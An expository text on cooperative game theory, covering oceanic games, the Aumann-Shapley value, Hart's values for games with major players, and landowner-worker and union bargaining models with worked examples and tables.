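For an electorate with major players, the practical decision is which holders to leave in the ocean. Suppose a company has one major player of weight $w$ and another holder of weight $s$, and someone counts the second holder as part of an ocean of total weight $\alpha$. Comparing the two interior formulas shows that this overstates the major player's value by exactly

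$$\frac{w\,s^2}{\alpha\,(\alpha - s)^2}.$$

For the 30% holder, the error is 0.0001 if the neglected holder has 1% of the votes, 0.0025 if it has 5%, and 0.012 if it has 10%. In most uses, a 5% holder can stay in the ocean of such a company.

The error grows with the square of $s$, as does the gain from forming a small block. This suggests a rule for small voters of any sizes. In an interior game with one major player, the oceanic formula overstates that player's value by a fraction roughly equal to the sum of the squares of the small voters' shares of the ocean, apart from rounding. A hundred equal small voters give a sum of 0.01 and an error of about 1%, and so does one holder with a tenth of the ocean among many tiny ones. Economists call this sum a Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration.

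Quotas close to unanimity require many more voters. The table gives the 30% holder's value at four quotas.

| Quota | 7 small voters | 70 small voters | 700 small voters | Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.423 | 0.428 | 0.429 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| 99% | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |

At a quota of 99%, the major player's value against 70 small voters is twice what the oceanic formula gives. The error depends on the number $k$ of small voters who could stay away without blocking a decision. If the quota is so high that the small voters cannot win alone, the major player's value exceeds the formula's result by a fraction of about $1/k$. With 70 small voters, $k$ is 10 at a quota of 90% and 1 at a quota of 99%. The formula can be inaccurate in the same way at very low quotas.

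With several major players, the oceanic formula can also be inaccurate in the middle of the range, wherever some of them together come within a few small votes of the quota. Take three blocks of 24.5% and 53 small voters with 0.5% each, at a quota of one half. Two blocks need just two more small voters. The oceanic formula gives the small voters a combined value of 0.008, but counting the orders in the finite game gives 0.017. The blocks' own values change little, from 0.331 each to 0.328. Counting the finite game is therefore the better way to value the small voters in such a company.

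## The Aumann-Shapley value, with and without major players

The oceanic formulas assume that the small players arrive at a steady rate and the major players at uniformly distributed times. Aumann and Shapley started instead from conditions that a value on a continuum should meet, and asked which rules do. For a wide range of games without major players, exactly one rule meets the conditions, and it gives every group of voters a share of power equal to its share of the votes. With major players, infinitely many rules meet them, and some give a 30% shareholder no power.

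### The conditions on a continuum

Each small player alone has value zero, so a value on a continuum must assign numbers to coalitions. Write $I$ for the set of all players and $(\varphi v)(S)$ for the value of coalition $S$ in the game $v$. If two coalitions have no members in common, the value of their union must be the sum of their values. A value is a rule for a whole space of games, which contains all sums, multiples and relabellings of its members. As for finite games, the rule must satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency. Symmetry now means that relabelling the players relabels their values in the same way.

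Positivity replaces the null-player condition. It requires that if new members never lower the worth of a coalition, no coalition has a negative value. It is mainly used to ensure that, on suitable spaces of games, a small change in the game causes only a small change in the values.

### Why power equals votes in a pure ocean

Take a company that has only small shareholders, and let $\mu(S)$ be the share of the votes that coalition $S$ holds. Divide the shareholders into ten groups with 10% of the votes each. A relabelling can exchange any two groups without changing anyone's votes, and therefore without changing which coalitions win. By symmetry the ten groups have equal values, and by efficiency the values add up to 1, so each group has a value of 0.1. The same argument works for groups of other sizes, so the power of any group $S$ is its share of the votes, $\mu(S)$, whatever the quota.

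Neyman gives the general version. If worth depends on a single non-atomic measure, so that $v(S) = f(\mu(S))$ and $\mu(I) = 1$, then every relabelling that preserves $\mu$ leaves the game unchanged. It must therefore leave the values unchanged too. The only additive games that all these relabellings leave unchanged are multiples of $\mu$, and efficiency determines the multiple:

$$\varphi(f\circ\mu) = f(1)\,\mu .$$

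The notation $f\circ\mu$ means the game in which $S$ has worth $f(\mu(S))$.

This argument leads to a contradiction when applied to unanimity. Suppose a resolution needs all the votes, except perhaps those of a set of shareholders with zero weight. Half the shareholders have three votes each and the other half have one, so the first half has three quarters of the votes and must have three quarters of the power. But if everybody had one vote, the same coalitions would win, because a coalition that has all the votes under one system has them all under the other. By the same argument, the first half must then have half the power. No rule can cover all games, because it would have to give both answers for the same game.

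In a finite electorate, half is the right answer because all players are equal under unanimity. On a continuum, the problem comes from where the worth jumps. With a quota of 60%, some coalitions win under one of the two voting systems and lose under the other, but no coalition does so with a quota of 100%.

### Two spaces with exactly one value

Aumann and Shapley therefore looked for spaces of games that exclude such cases. One is pNA, the space of smooth games, which are limits of combinations of powers of non-atomic measures. A game $f\circ\mu$ belongs to pNA exactly when $f$ is absolutely continuous, meaning that $f$ is the integral of its derivative and so has no jumps.

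The larger space bv′NA also allows jumps. It consists of combinations of games $f\circ\mu$ and their limits, where $f$ is a difference of two increasing functions and is continuous at 0 and 1. (Here "bv" stands for "bounded variation", "NA" for "non-atomic", and the prime for continuity at 0 and 1.) Every voting game without major players belongs to bv′NA if the quota lies strictly between 0 and 1. Conversely, any game in bv′NA in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1, and its worth never falls when members join, is a weighted majority game.

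Aumann and Shapley proved that each of the two spaces has exactly one value. Uniqueness follows from the single-measure formula $\varphi(f\circ\mu) = f(1)\mu$, which linearity extends to all linear combinations of such games and continuity extends to their limits. Positivity implies continuity on these spaces. Milchtaich (1998), in *Vector Measure Games Based on Measures with Values in an Infinite Dimensional Vector Space*, describes the value on pNA as the only continuous linear rule that turns $\mu^k$ into $\mu$ for every non-atomic probability measure $\mu$ and every power $k$.

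Existence is harder to prove, because the same game can often be written as a sum in several ways, and all of them must give the same values. Neyman outlines a proof that he developed with Jean-François Mertens. For a game $v = \sum_i f_i\circ\mu_i$, the value of $S$ should be $\sum_i f_i(1)\mu_i(S)$. The main step is to show that this number is never negative when adding members never lowers a coalition's worth.

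A theorem of Lyapunov's from 1940 makes this possible. For any finite list of non-atomic measures and any fraction $t$, there is a coalition $T$ that has exactly the fraction $t$ of every measure on the list. Such a coalition is a perfect sample of the population. The theorem also provides a slightly larger coalition $R$ that contains $T$ and has $t + \varepsilon\mu_i(S)$ of each measure, as if a small piece of $S$ had joined the sample. Then $v(R) - v(T)$ is not negative. Averaging this difference over $t$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives, for each term of the sum,

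$$\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^{1-\varepsilon}\big[f(t+\varepsilon a) - f(t)\big]\,dt \;\to\; f(1)\,a \qquad (\varepsilon\to 0),$$

where $a$ is the measure of $S$. Almost everything in the two integrals cancels, apart from a short stretch near $t=1$ and another near $t=0$. The proof needs $f$ to be continuous at these two ends, and this requirement excludes unanimity.

If two sums represent the same game, their difference is the game in which every coalition is worth zero. No one can have a negative value in that game or in its negative, so all its values are zero and the two sums give the same values.

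Additivity was the hardest condition to justify for finite games, but it is not needed on pNA. Dov Monderer and Neyman showed in 1988 that continuity and a condition comparing games can replace linearity and positivity. Under this condition, if the members of $S$ add at least as much to every coalition in one game as they do in another, then $S$ has at least as high a value in the first game. The Aumann-Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule on pNA that satisfies both conditions. Voting games lie outside pNA, so the result does not answer the objection to additivity for the games where it matters most.

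### The diagonal formula

Worth can depend on several measures at once, for example on how much of each of several resources a coalition has. Suppose $v(S) = f(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_n(S))$, where each measure has total 1 and $f$ has continuous derivatives. Then

$$(\varphi v)(S) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mu_i(S)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The integrand is the rate at which a small piece of $S$ raises the worth of a perfect sample of size $t$, and the integral averages this rate over all sample sizes. The formula uses the derivatives only on the diagonal from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$, where all coordinates are equal. The integral is again the random-arrival average, with every type of player arriving at the same pace.

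Take a market with a continuum of buyers and another of sellers, in which a coalition is worth the share of all possible buyer-seller pairs that it contains. If $\mu_1(S)$ is its share of the buyers and $\mu_2(S)$ its share of the sellers, then $v(S) = \mu_1(S)\mu_2(S)$. With $f(x,y) = xy$, both derivatives equal $t$ on the diagonal, so

$$(\varphi v)(S) = \mu_1(S)\int_0^1 t\,dt + \mu_2(S)\int_0^1 t\,dt = \frac{\mu_1(S)+\mu_2(S)}{2}.$$

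The value is the mean of the two measures. A coalition with 20% of the buyers and 40% of the sellers is worth 0.08 on its own, but its value is 0.30. The sellers as a group are worth nothing without buyers, but their value is one half.

Milchtaich's one-line description leads to the same answer without any calculus. The product is a combination of squares,

$$\mu_1\mu_2 = 2\Big(\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac12\mu_1^2 - \tfrac12\mu_2^2 ,$$

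and replacing the square of each measure by the measure gives $(\mu_1+\mu_2) - \tfrac12\mu_1 - \tfrac12\mu_2$, which is the mean again.

In this example a finite market has exactly the same values. If player $i$ has a share $a_i$ of one measure and $b_i$ of the other, the players who arrive earlier have on average half of what the others have, and $i$'s expected contribution is

$$a_i\,\frac{1-b_i}{2} + b_i\,\frac{1-a_i}{2} + a_ib_i = \frac{a_i+b_i}{2}.$$

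For other smooth games the formula is approximate, but when all players are small enough, its error for each player is at most a small fraction of that player's size. This bound can fail in voting games, as it does for the lone one-vote voter among two-vote voters.

The formula also explains why the value was zero in the game that made a perfect shuffle impossible, in which two halves of the ocean have weights $a$ and $b$ in the room and worth is $(a-b)^3$. The rate of change, $3(a-b)^2$, is zero everywhere on the diagonal, where $a=b$. The worth of lopsided coalitions has no effect on the value. Neyman proved in 1977 that every continuous value has this property, so any such value is the same for two games that agree on all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples.

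### Two ways to recover a random order

No single shuffle of the continuum works for every smooth game, but two constructions explain why the diagonal formula looks like an average over random orders.

The asymptotic value, which goes back to Kannai, replaces the continuum with finite games. One divides the players into finitely many groups, treats each group as one player, and calculates the Shapley values. One then keeps subdividing the groups so that any two players are eventually separated. If a coalition's value approaches the same limit however the divisions are made, this limit is its asymptotic value. There are finitely many groups at every stage, so an ordinary random order exists. When the groups are small and have independent uniform arrival times, those that have arrived by time $t$ form a nearly perfect sample of size $t$, and the diagonal formula follows.

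The mixing value, which keeps the continuum of players and repeatedly mixes a single order, works on pNA but not for voting games. In any one order, a single pivotal player gets all the credit, so a coalition's credit is either 0 or 1. Mixing can change which player is pivotal but doesn't divide the credit, so the credit of a coalition with half of the votes can't approach one half.

Dividing the players into groups does yield a value for voting games. Neyman (1981), in *Singular Games Have Asymptotic Values*, used the theorem on large electorates without major players to show that every game $f\circ\mu$ in bv′NA has an asymptotic value.

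Suppose a decision needs the support of 50% of the shares and 60% of the shareholders by head count, with no major players under either measure. The arrivals form a nearly perfect sample of the ocean, so the share count passes its quota well before the head count does, and the pivotal player is always the one who completes the 60% of heads. The asymptotic value therefore depends only on the head count, and holders of many shares have no more power than holders of few. If both quotas are 60%, chance imbalances in the arrivals determine which quota is met last. These imbalances depend on how one divides the ocean, so the game has no asymptotic value.

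The same problem arises when a product needs equal amounts from three groups of suppliers and worth is the smallest of the three shares. A new arrival raises the worth only if it belongs to the group that is scarcest among those already present. If one divides all three groups equally finely, each is scarcest a third of the time. If one divides the first group much more coarsely than the other two, its share fluctuates far more than theirs, so it is scarcest half of the time and each of the others a quarter. Both kinds of division can continue without end, so the limits differ. The axioms still require that each group get a third, because a relabelling can exchange the three groups. In 1988, Mertens constructed a value that covers such games by averaging derivatives at random points around the diagonal.

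### Infinitely many values with major players

The argument that power equals votes used relabellings to exchange groups with equal votes. This no longer works when the company has a 30% shareholder, because a relabelling sends one player to one player and so can't exchange that shareholder with a crowd of small ones who hold 30% between them. Relabellings move major players only to major players and small players only to small ones. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, gives this as the reason a rule can treat major and small players differently and still satisfy symmetry.

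Hart used this freedom to construct a family of values. The ocean is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, as in Milnor and Shapley's model, but the major players' arrival times are drawn independently from any probability distribution on the interval. Each major player's value is its expected contribution on arrival. The small players share the rest in proportion to their weights.

For one major player of weight $w$ in the voting game $[q; w; \alpha]$, let $F(x)$ be the probability that the player arrives by time $x$. The player is pivotal if it arrives between $(q-w)/\alpha$ and $q/\alpha$. If no single moment has positive probability, then

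$$\varphi = F\!\left(\frac{q}{\alpha}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{q-w}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $F$ is 0 for negative times and 1 for times after 1. With $F(x) = x$ this is the oceanic value, $w/\alpha$ in an interior game. Any other $F$ gives a different value for some quotas and weights. Hart proved this by choosing the quota and the weight so that the player is pivotal in exactly one chosen stretch of time. If two distributions differ, some stretch has different probabilities under them, and the corresponding voting game has different values.

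For the 30% holder facing an ocean of 70%, the formula gives these values:

| Arrival time of the 30% holder | Quota 40% | Quota 50% | Quota 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $F(x) = x$ | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Mostly early, $F(x) = 2x - x^2$ | 0.551 | 0.429 | 0.306 |
| Mostly late, $F(x) = x^2$ | 0.306 | 0.429 | 0.551 |
| Mostly in the middle, $F(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$ | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.551 |
| Uniform between 2/7 and 5/7 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 |
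| Uniform between 0 and 2/7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At a quota of one half, the value can be anything from 0 to 1. The early and late distributions give the same value as the uniform one there, because the stretch in which the player is pivotal is centred in the interval. At a quota of 60%, they give very different values. In the last row, the large holder always commits before the small ones have supplied enough votes for its 30% to complete a majority.

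The choice also matters when two large holders compete. If each holds 40% and the ocean holds 20%, the ocean's value is the probability that the two arrive in different halves of the interval, which is $2F(\tfrac12)\big(1-F(\tfrac12)\big)$. Uniform arrival gives the maximum, one half, and the mostly early distribution gives 0.375.

Hart needed two theorems to show that these rules satisfy the axioms. The first covers every distribution in which no single moment has positive probability. It applies to the analogue of bv′NA for measures with finitely many major players, which contains all voting games with finitely many major players and a quota strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem allows any distribution, including one in which the major player always arrives at the same moment, but it restricts how worth may jump. A space may contain voting games in which a coalition wins on reaching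 the quota, or games in which it must exceed the quota, but not both. Hart left open whether the restriction is necessary.

All these values equal the Aumann-Shapley value when a game has no major players. They equal the Shapley value when a game has finitely many players and no ocean, because independent draws from the same distribution make every order of the major players equally likely. The axioms leave open only when major players arrive relative to the ocean.

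Haimanko (2000) proved that every value on pM, the space of smooth games that may have major players, is a mixture of Hart's values. In a mixture, one first draws the distribution at random and then draws every major player's arrival time from it. A companion paper, *Nonsymmetric values of nonatomic and mixed games* (2000), drops the symmetry condition, so each player can have a separate distribution of arrival times. Hart's values are the special case in which all small players share one distribution and all major players share another.

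### What the limits of finite games select

Hart thought the multiplicity of values called for better axioms, which would leave only the value with uniform arrival. Limits of finite games lead to the same value without new axioms. In *Asymptotic Value of Mixed Games*, Fogelman and Quinzii (1980) approximated smooth games with finitely many major players by finite games, keeping the major players whole and dividing the ocean ever more finely. The Shapley values of the finite games converge to Hart's value with the uniform distribution.

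Their theorem concerns the space pFL, which contains powers of measures with finitely many major players, combinations of these powers, and limits of the combinations. If $\omega(S)$ is a coalition's total weight, including its major players, the theorem applies to any game $f(\omega(S))$ with an absolutely continuous $f$. A major player of weight $w$ then has the value

$$\int_0^1 \big[f(\alpha t + w) - f(\alpha t)\big]\,dt .$$

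If worth is the square of total weight, this integral is exactly $w$, so a 30% holder has a value of 0.30. Its value would be 0.23 under the mostly early distribution and 0.37 under the mostly late one. If worth is the cube of total weight, its value under uniform arrival is 0.269. A large player's value can thus differ from its weight in smooth games as well as in votes.

A smooth game is an average of voting games. For an increasing $f$ that starts at 0,

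$$f(\omega(S)) = \int_0^1 f'(q)\,\mathbf 1\{\omega(S)\ge q\}\,dq ,$$

so a player's value in it is the average of its voting values over all quotas, weighted by $f'(q)$. For the square the weights are $2q$. Since a major player is as strong at a quota of $q$ as at $1-q$, the weighted average equals the plain average over all quotas, which is the player's weight.

The averaging also shows why the 1980 theorem does not settle the case of voting. Averages over quotas can converge even when the values at a particular quota do not, so voting games needed separate proofs. Shapiro and Shapley's theorem already gave the limits for the major players, and in 1979 Neyman proved convergence for the small players in games with finitely many major players. *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value* (Neyman 1988) extended the result to games with infinitely many major players and an ocean. Uniform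 arrival times appear in that limit too.

### Whether this justifies uniform arrival

For anyone who uses the continuum only as an approximation, the limit theorems settle which distribution of arrival times to use. A company with 70,000 small shareholders is a finite game. If its Shapley value is the right measure of power, a continuum model with any other distribution is a bad approximation. The theorems are needed because the limit might have depended on how one divides the ocean, as it does with the three groups of suppliers.

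They give no independent reason for the uniform distribution, though, because the finite Shapley value already contains it. In a finite game, symmetry makes a large shareholder equally likely to have any position in the queue. As the number of small shareholders grows, these equally likely positions become a uniformly distributed arrival time.

Hart's other values are also limits of finite rules. In one such rule, for the finite company with one 30% holder and $n$ small shareholders, the small shareholders' arrival times are uniform and the large holder's time is drawn from $F(x) = x^2$, as if it arrived with the later of two representatives. This rule satisfies linearity, positivity and efficiency but violates symmetry. If decisions require unanimity, all $n+1$ players are interchangeable and the last to arrive is pivotal, but the large holder is last with probability $2/(n+2)$, nearly twice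 an equal share for large $n$.

With 700 small shareholders, that means 0.0028 where symmetry requires 0.0014. In the limit both numbers are zero, so checking the axioms on the continuum cannot reveal the violation. At a quota of 60%, however, the two rules still give the 30% holder different values in the limit, 0.551 and 0.429.

One extra condition would restore the lost link. Suppose worth is the product of the shares that a coalition has of $n$ separate groups. If all the groups belong to the ocean, a relabelling can exchange them, so each has a value of $1/n$. If one group is a single major player who arrives at time $X$, no relabelling can exchange it with the others, and Hart's rule gives that player the average of $X^{n-1}$. Requiring this average to equal $1/n$ for every $n$ forces $X$ to be uniformly distributed.

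The finite Shapley value always meets this requirement, because such a game is an average of games in which one representative from each group must be present, and the representatives are interchangeable. The condition therefore extends the finite symmetry axiom to the continuum. Someone who doubts that the queue should treat a 30% holder the same as a holder of one share has no more reason to accept the axiom in this form.

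## An owner of land or capital facing a continuum of workers

The output of a farm or firm can vary in amount, unlike a vote, which is either won or lost. Suppose one person owns all the land in a district, and a continuum of workers with total mass 1 has only its labour. The owner and a mass $x$ of the workers together produce a crop worth $f(x)$, where $f$ is increasing and $f(0) = 0$. Workers without the owner produce nothing. Shapley described the finite version, with a landlord and some peasants, in his 1967 paper. He took it from *Ownership and the Production Function*, an article he wrote with the economist Martin Shubik.

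### The owner's share

The owner is the only major player, so its arrival time $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. At that moment a mass $t$ of workers is in the room, and output jumps from 0 to $f(t)$. The owner's value and the workers' total value are therefore

$$\varphi = \int_0^1 f(t)\,dt, \qquad \Phi = f(1) - \int_0^1 f(t)\,dt .$$

Stancsics (2022), in *The value of being indispensable*, also gives a direct formula for the workers. Those who arrive at time $t$ add output at the rate $f'(t)$ if the owner is already there, which has probability $t$, and add nothing otherwise. So

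$$\Phi = \int_0^1 t f'(t)\,dt ,$$

and integration by parts confirms that the two formulas agree. On a graph of $f$, the owner gets the area under the curve, and the workers get the area between the curve and the horizontal line at height $f(1)$.

Stancsics finds that if $f(x) = x^a$, the owner gets $1/(a+1)$ of the output and the workers get the rest. If $f(x) = \sqrt x$, each additional worker adds less than the one before, and the owner gets $2/3$. If $f(x) = x$, every worker adds the same amount, and the owner gets half.

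Shapley compared this division with competitive wages, under which every worker earns the marginal product of labour at full employment, $f'(1)$, and the owner keeps the rest. The table adds two more production functions to his comparison. In the last one, half the workers can produce the whole crop.

| $f(x)$ | Owner's value | Workers' value | Workers under competitive wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt x$ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
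| $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | impossible |
| $2x$ up to 1, then constant | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

With $f(x) = x$, competitive wages use up the entire crop and leave nothing for the land, although nobody could grow anything without it. Competitive wages depend only on how much output falls when one worker leaves, not on how much it falls when the owner leaves. The value depends on both. A worker adds nothing in the half of all orders in which the worker arrives before the owner, and the owner gets credit for being able to withhold the land.

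This does not always favour the owner. When half of the workers are superfluous, competition drives the wage to zero, but the workers still get a quarter of the value because the owner sometimes arrives when labour is scarce. With diminishing or constant returns to labour, $f'(t)$ is never below $f'(1)$, so the workers' value is at least half of the competitive wage bill. The ratio of their value to the wage bill is lowest in the linear case.

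With $f(x) = x^2$, the competitive wage bill would be twice the crop, so no owner could pay it. The value still divides the crop between the owner and the workers.

### Dividing up the land

Competitive wages make more sense when there are many landowners, none of whom can influence the wage. The effect of dividing up the land depends on how well small farms work.

Suppose first that production has constant returns to scale, so a farm half the size with half the workers produces half as much. A farm with a share $c$ of the land and a mass $l$ of workers then produces $F(l,c) = c\,f(l/c)$. If a continuum of small owners holds the land, there are no major players, and the diagonal formula gives the value. The marginal product of labour is $f'(l/c)$, which equals $f'(1)$ everywhere on the diagonal, so the workers get the competitive wage bill. With $f(x) = \sqrt x$, dividing up the land lowers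 the landowners' share from $2/3$ to $1/2$.

Shapley considered small farms that are inefficient, with $F(l,c) = c\,f(l)$. For $f(x) = \sqrt x$, two farms, each with half the land and half the workers, produce 0.707 in total, while a single farm produces 1. The diagonal formula gives the landowners $\int_0^1 f(t)\,dt$ in total, as much as a single owner would get. Dividing the land doesn't change labour's share here, because a small owner needs the other owners' land as well as workers.

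Stancsics considers several owners who are perfect substitutes, so production needs only one of them. Only the first owner to arrive adds anything. With $m$ owners and $f(x) = x$, the owners together get $1/(m+1)$ of the output, so a second owner reduces their total from a half to a third. With $f(x) = \sqrt x$, their total falls from 0.667 to 0.533. This calculation assumes that only one group can produce at a time. Otherwise, with $\sqrt x$, two owners with half of the workers each would produce more than a single group with all the workers.

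An owner also has a lower value if the workers can earn something elsewhere. If a mass $t$ of workers can earn $f_0(t)$ without the owner, the owner adds only $f(t) - f_0(t)$ on arrival. Suppose $f(x) = \sqrt x$ and the whole workforce could earn 0.3 elsewhere, with each worker earning the same. The owner's value then falls by 0.15, from 0.667 to 0.517.

### When the workers unite

If all workers join one union, the game has just two players and neither can produce anything without the other. They get half each, whatever the production function. With $k$ unions of equal size, the owner is equally likely to arrive after any number of them from 0 to $k$, so

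$$\varphi = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k} f\!\left(\frac jk\right).$$

This is Shapley's formula for a landlord with $k$ peasants, with a union in place of each peasant. For $f(x) = \sqrt x$, the owner gets 0.5 against one union, 0.569 against two and about 0.646 against ten, close to the 0.667 against unorganised workers.

Levy and Shapley's *Individual and Collective Wage Bargaining* (1997) developed this into a model of wage negotiation. The employer and any unions are major players, and the unorganised workers form the ocean. All workers are equally productive in the firm but may have different opportunities outside it. The paper compares several levels of unionisation.

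Uniting does not always help workers. With $f(x) = x$ the owner gets half however many unions there are, and with $f(x) = x^2$ a single union reduces the workers' share from $2/3$ to $1/2$. The merger of two unions that each represent half of the workforce shows why. It changes the workers' total value by

$$\frac{2f(\tfrac12) - f(1)}{6},$$

which is a gain of 0.069 for $\sqrt x$ and a loss of 0.083 for $x^2$.

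Under diminishing returns, with output $\sqrt x$, the owner still produces 71% as much if one union walks out, so a strike is a strong threat only if both unions join it. With $x^2$, a walkout by either union cuts output by three quarters. Each union then has a strong threat on its own, and merging would leave them with one such threat instead of two.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived a general test for whether such a merger is profitable, using a third difference of the worth function. For the two unions, the surplus is how much more they produce together than separately, and the third difference is how much the owner's presence changes that surplus. The surplus is zero without the owner and $f(1) - 2f(\tfrac12)$ with the owner, so the merger is profitable if $f(1) - 2f(\tfrac12)$ is negative.

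The most extreme case is a task that needs everyone. Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, considers three people who get a dollar to divide only if all of them agree. They get a third each. If two of them merge, the merged pair and the third person get half each, so the pair has 50 cents instead of 67. Cave calculates this with the Nash bargaining solution, but the Shapley value gives the same numbers.

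Even when a union of everyone would pay, workers may prefer to stay outside it. With $f(x) = \sqrt x$, suppose half of the workers unite and the rest remain an ocean. On arriving at time $t$, the union finds the owner there with probability $t$, so its value is

$$\int_0^1 t\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{1+t}{2}} - \sqrt{\tfrac t2}\,\right]dt = \frac{4-\sqrt2}{15} \approx 0.172 .$$

Its members had $1/6$, or 0.167, before the union formed. The workers outside the union gain exactly three times as much as the members, going from 0.167 to 0.184, and the owner loses the sum of the two gains. This calculation leaves out any cost of running the union, which would strengthen the incentive to let others organise.

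Wage negotiations between a firm and its workers can lead to Shapley values, but this depends on the bargaining procedure. In 1996, Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel described a game in which a firm bargains with its workers individually, and concluded that everyone receives their Shapley value. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, showed that this game leads to different payoffs. They designed another, the "Rolodex game", that does produce Shapley values.

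Stancsics allows for unequal bargaining strength by giving the owner a weight $\lambda$, which changes the owner's probability of arriving by time $t$ from $t$ to $t^\lambda$. With $f(x) = \sqrt x$, the owner then gets $\lambda/(\lambda + \tfrac12)$. A weight of 1 gives the Shapley value, and a weight of one half happens to give the competitive division. As the weight grows, the owner's share approaches the whole output, as if the owner could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The model does not determine $\lambda$, so a user would have to estimate it from actual wages.

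### The core with one owner and with several

The core, another way to divide the output, is the set of all divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving and producing on its own. It can contain many divisions, whereas the value always gives a single one for this game.

With one owner, a group of workers of size $\tau$ cannot receive more than $f(1) - f(1-\tau)$, the output it adds, because otherwise the owner and the other workers would do better without it. With diminishing returns, this limit per worker is strictest for very small groups, whose members can earn at most $f'(1)$ each. Any wages from zero up to that level are in the core, so the competitive wage, $f'(1)$, is the most that the core allows workers.

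When output is $\sqrt x$, the workers' total in the core ranges from 0 to 0.5, which includes their value of 0.333. When half of the workers are superfluous, the core gives workers nothing, because the owner could dismiss any half of them without losing output. Their value of 0.25 is therefore outside the core.

Such disagreements disappear in an important class of games without major players. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, Aumann and Shapley (1970) proved that the core contains a single outcome, equal to the value, under two main assumptions. The first is superadditivity, which means that two separate coalitions can achieve at least as much together as apart. The second is homogeneity of degree 1, a form of constant returns, so a perfect sample of half the population is worth half as much as the whole. Neyman's statement of the theorem also requires the game to be smooth near the diagonal.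 Farms with a continuum of owners and constant returns meet these conditions if $f(x) = \sqrt x$, and the core and the value both give each side half.

The two solutions behave very differently in the cases between one owner and a continuum of owners. Suppose $k$ owners hold equal amounts of land and face a continuum of workers, and production is $F(l,c) = \sqrt{lc}$, which has constant returns.

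| Number of equal landowners | Owners' total value | Owners' total in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 0.5 |
| Continuum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For two owners, the value follows from the number of owners present at time $t$. With probability $2t(1-t)$ exactly one is there, and half of the land is available. With probability $t^2$ both are there. The workers' total value is therefore

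$$\Phi = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{2t(1-t)}{\sqrt2} + t^2\right]\frac{1}{2\sqrt t}\,dt \approx 0.389 ,$$

and the owners have the other 0.611.

The core shrinks to the competitive outcome as soon as there are two owners. If the workers are split in half, each owner can produce half of the total output with either half, so in the core each owner and their workers must together get exactly what they produce. Since this is true for every such split, all workers must earn the same wage. If that wage were below 0.5, an owner could do better by leaving with more than half of the workers, and if it were above 0.5, by leaving with fewer than half.

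In 1973 Benyamin Shitovitz proved a general theorem of this kind for exchange markets, in which traders have goods instead of a production function. If a market has a continuum of small traders and at least two large traders with identical endowments and preferences, every outcome in the core is competitive. The theorem requires all traders' preferences to be continuous and increasing, and the large traders' preferences to be convex as well.

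The core implies that two identical large traders compete as fiercely as infinitely many small ones. This is hard to believe, because real duopolies often keep wages down or prices up. The value more plausibly implies that the owners' advantage declines gradually as their number grows. Wooders and Zame proved a convergence result for a broad class of large games with money. If every player has enough close substitutes, no coalition can improve on the Shapley value by more than a small amount per member. A sole landowner has no substitute, so the result doesn't apply to the first row of the table.

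### Monopolies that hurt their members

Forming a monopoly can, surprisingly, hurt the traders who form it. In *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973), Aumann constructed exchange markets with one large trader and a continuum of small ones in which outcomes in the core leave the monopolist worse off than competitive trade would.

A small market for gloves shows how owners can lose by uniting. A pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Two people have one left glove each, one dealer has two right gloves, and a second dealer has one. In the core, each owner of a left glove gets a full dollar, because either of them could trade with the second dealer if the first dealer asked for a share. If the two owners unite into a syndicate, they control all the left gloves, but the second dealer can complete only one of their two pairs. They need the first dealer for the other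 pair, and that dealer can now hold out for a share. In the core, the syndicate can then get anything from one to two dollars, so its members may get less than before, but never more.

Several later results limit how often this can happen. Cave reports that Dov Samet ruled it out for markets of Aumann's kind in which all traders have differentiable utility functions. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) shows that, in economies with one large trader and small traders of a single type, any core outcome is at least as good for the monopolist as some competitive outcome if it treats all small traders equally or if they all have the same homogeneous preferences. Under such preferences, the mix of goods a trader wants does not change with wealth. The paper also gives an example in which the result fails without these conditions.

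A monopolist can also do better in the core than in the textbook theory, where the monopolist chooses a quantity and small traders buy at the resulting price. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2025), in *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange*, study a market with two goods, one held entirely by the monopolist and the other by a continuum of small traders. They assume that preferences are well behaved and that each quantity demanded corresponds to a single price. Under these assumptions, for every textbook monopoly outcome, the core contains another that is better for the monopolist and no better for the small traders. In the core, the monopolist need not offer everyone the same price.

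Some economists hoped that the Shapley value would explain monopoly power better than the core does. Guesnerie (1976), in *Monopoly, syndicate and shapley value*, examined conjectures about this. Gardner (1976), in *Shapley Value And Disadvantageous Monopoly*, notes that in earlier examples of large economies, one with production and one with exchange, monopoly always raised the value of its members. He showed that generalising the examples means this need not hold, and concluded that the value has only "a limited success" in explaining monopoly power.

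When there is surplus labour, forming a monopoly can lower the landowners' value. Suppose a farm's output is the smaller of its amount of land and twice its amount of labour, and half of the workers are enough to use all the land. If the land belongs to a continuum of small owners, any nearly perfect sample of the population also has too many workers, so labour is never scarce and the landowners get the whole output. If the landowners unite into a single player, this player sometimes arrives when fewer than half of the workers are in the room, and its value is only 0.75 of the output. In the core, the landowners get everything whether they unite or not.

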